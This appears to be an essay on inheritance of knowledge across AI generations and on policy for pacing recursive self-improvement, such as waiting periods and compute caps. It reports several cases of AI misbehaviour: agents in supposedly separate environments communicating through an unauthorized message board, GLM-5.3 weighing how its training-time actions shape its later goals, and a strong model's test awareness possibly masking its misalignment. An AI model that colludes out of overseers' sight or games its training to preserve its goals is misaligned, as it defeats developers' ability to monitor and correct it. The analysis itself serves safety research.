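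*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out some implications, and trains briefly on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop reinforces the kinds of material that led to better answers. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when the model made several updates in a row, the later ones damaged what it had learned from the earlier ones.

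*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, updates part of a model's weights while it reads a long document. Each update is a gradient step on predicting the document's next tokens. As in MAML, the outer loop finds starting weights from which these steps work well. The updated weights hold a compressed version of the text, so the model needs to attend only to a limited window of recent text. Each new document begins from the original starting weights.

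*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model and its optimizer together as a set of learning problems that update at different speeds. Some parts change with nearly every token and others much less often, so the slow parts can keep information that the fast parts would overwrite. Each part then has its own lifetime, which makes it hard to say where one lifetime ends.

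Pope's first condition is met more clearly here than in pretraining. The developer deliberately builds an inner optimizer and gives it an objective that doesn't include human values, such as predicting a document. The second condition isn't met, because the inner optimizer makes few updates compared with the training that produced its starting weights. Whether the third is met depends on whether anybody tests the model after it has changed.

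A company could begin inheritance just by no longer resetting the weights. The change could be abrupt, but the forgetting in SEAL suggests that r would be well below 1, and at r = 0.5 knowledge can at most double. The company would also need a way to combine what a million separate sessions have learned, since copying the weights from one session, as PBT does, discards what the others learned.

### Agents that keep and share notes

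Written memory avoids both problems, since notes don't overwrite each other and an agent can read notes from many sources. Group-Evolving Agents share records by design, and hyperagents began keeping notes without being told to. In these systems the language model's weights are frozen, and almost all the compute goes into the agents' work. These systems may have no outer loop until the company trains its next model.

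Agents may learn a lot in use that nobody keeps. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited figures for how they use their compute, and give an example in which 19% of compute serves customers and the company trains on only 2% of that. If these made-up numbers were about right, 98% of the experience from serving customers would be lost, and keeping it all would give the company fifty times as much experience to train on. The gain in ability would be far smaller, because thousands of customers ask for much the same thing.

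Tests with and without notes give a better idea of how much the lost learning is worth. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 write notes, skills and tools added about 34 points. That figure measures the benefit within one game, and the gain from inheritance is limited by how much would carry over to a different game.

Memory could also make it possible to meet Pope's second condition. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 146 days to write 1.26 billion, while a thousand agents that pool their notes need three and a half hours. The comparison is crude because most tokens add nothing worth noting, but it shows that sharing increases the number of tokens agents can draw on far more than longer chains of thought do. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the tasks people set and how closely they monitor the agents.

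Developers may not even know that sharing has begun. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly separate environments had been communicating through an unauthorized message board. (METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models.)

### Training on the outputs of earlier models

A company can also train a new model on filtered solutions or conversations written by an existing model, which is generational training on a large scale. The new model's training run is a lifetime, and the company's choice of teacher and data is the outer loop. A run makes perhaps a million weight updates per choice, about a thousandth of Pope's figure. Developers also choose the training data and can test the model as it learns, so none of the three conditions clearly holds, even though inheritance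 is strong.

Research on subliminal learning showed that traits can pass along with skills by this route when the two models share a base. A model might also influence its successors deliberately if it understood that its outputs would become training data. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has seen roughly this sort of reasoning. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without any prompting, that training might make its current behaviour more likely later, and takes this into account when deciding how to act.

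In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seems to protect goals it thinks its developers want it to have. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals, as in deceptive alignment. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning.

These examples weaken the comparison with evolution, because an inner learner such as GLM-5.3 can sometimes reason about its outer loop, whereas no animal before humans knew that selection was acting on it. Neither Pope nor Soares relied on this difference. The examples don't show that GLM-5.3 succeeded in steering its training.

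### AI systems that do AI research

The widest loop spans a whole company. AI agents write code and run experiments, the results go into the next model, and that model does more of the research. The agents inherit both the skills in the weights and nearly everything that earlier agents and people wrote down. In the accumulation model, this mainly raises b, which measures how much existing knowledge helps in acquiring more.

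METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect inside one company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, staffing and computing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

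The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement* less than a year away. This is when AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. A single doubling is too little data to extrapolate far. In the accumulation model, a process that would stall and one that would grow exponentially looked almost the same after ten generations.

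So far the curves show acceleration but no clear jump. The losses that 机器之心 lists for Anthropic's models fell by about 0.0023 a month between March 2023 and June 2024. They fell about one and a half times as fast, by about 0.0036 a month, between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased November model. The recent fall looks steeper on a plot because three Sonnet models between these periods all had the same loss. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, which on its own looks something like a jump, but that the capability index has not sped up to match.

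Kaplan also thinks that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Compute may still be the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. This suggests that the methods and data one generation of models passes to the next matter more than the size of any one training run, and that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow the loop.

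One reason to doubt a runaway loop is that many algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, research would yield less than past experience suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but expects the effect to be small. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, when compute has hardly changed, so their figures should include little of the gain that depends on growing compute. Davidson uses made-up numbers for illustration and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

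Pope's conditions mostly fail here for now. A doubled pace is far short of a billionfold advantage, and people still direct the work. The third condition is most likely to change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

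| Practice | Built on purpose, no human values in its objective | Billions of times more inner optimization | No supervision or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | No | No |
| Long chains of thought | Partly | No | Partly |
| Meta-reinforcement learning for agents | Partly | No | Partly |
| Weight updates in use | Yes, for the inner update itself | No | Partly |
| Agents with memory | Depends on the task | Possible if many agents pool notes | Depends on the operator |
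| Training on earlier outputs | No | No | No |
| AI-run AI research | Partly | No | Not yet |

No row meets all three conditions, which supports Pope's view that developers wouldn't recreate the human case. But the last three rows have the strongest inheritance and satisfy the conditions no better than the other rows, so the conditions are a poor guide to where passing on knowledge might raise capability.

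### What developers can measure

The most direct test is to run the same system with and without inheritance. A developer could give two matched groups of agents the same compute, let one group start sharing notes halfway through, and see whether only that group starts improving faster. Plotting the best agent separately from the average would show whether sharing raises the highest capability reached or only helps the weaker agents catch up.

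A developer can also estimate r. Let S₀ be the score of an agent with no records, S₁ its score after a full lifetime, and S₂ the score of a fresh agent that has just received its records. Then

r ≈ (S₂ − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀)

Suppose an agent completes 40 tasks a day at first and 70 at the end, and its successor starts at 61. The successor starts with 21 of the 30 tasks a day that the agent gained, so r is 0.7. The basic accumulation model then puts the limit at 30/(1 − 0.7) = 100 above the start, or 140 a day. If the successor had started at 43, r would be 0.1 and the limit about 73, so sharing would add little. The estimate will be too low if knowledge also speeds up learning, which one can check by seeing whether the successor itself gains more than 30.

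An agent's memory may change its behaviour as well as its skill, so safety tests run with an empty memory are weak evidence of how the same agent will behave after a month of work. The developer should repeat the tests with the accumulated notes in place, and again with irrelevant notes of the same length, to separate the effect of the notes' content from that of a longer input. When models train on earlier models' outputs, developers should run the same tests of goals on every generation. Højmark and Newman want such tests throughout training, because a model that fakes good behaviour matters most while its weights can still change.

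Pretraining loss would miss most of this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and stay within each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a weak basis for a limit. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and a limit might push it to do more reinforcement learning on weaker models. Loss would also miss the effect of shared notes, which don't change it.

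Kaplan has some evidence that the drawbacks of heavier reinforcement learning would outweigh its benefits. Four Claude models went through later training together, and their misalignment scores in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so its score may understate its misalignment. According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain.

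### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit how soon one generation of models can be used to improve the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait considerably longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

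In the accumulation model, a wait lengthens the time between generations but does not change r or b, so a process that would have grown exponentially still does, but more slowly in calendar time. The extra time could be valuable if evaluators use it to find a model's flaws before it shapes its successor.

The main objection is that the wait gains very little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is this short, even though every generation has to wait, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Amodei had earlier written of gaining an extra year or two.

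Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week delay to pretraining would push full automation back by two or three days. These figures agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's, but the two sets aren't independent because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland also stresses how uncertain the figures are.

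*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. Even if Claude took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 84 days.

Larsen and Dean would limit compute instead. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute would delay a runaway loop by about a year, though they don't think a year would be enough either. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

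A waiting period would also have to cover every way a new model could pass on what it has learned. A company could keep the model out of its research teams and still train the next one on the new model's outputs, or let older agents read the new model's notes. Amodei's wording, which bars any use that would enhance future frontier models, seems broad enough to forbid both. To enforce it, evaluators would have to see where training data comes from and which agents can read one another's records.
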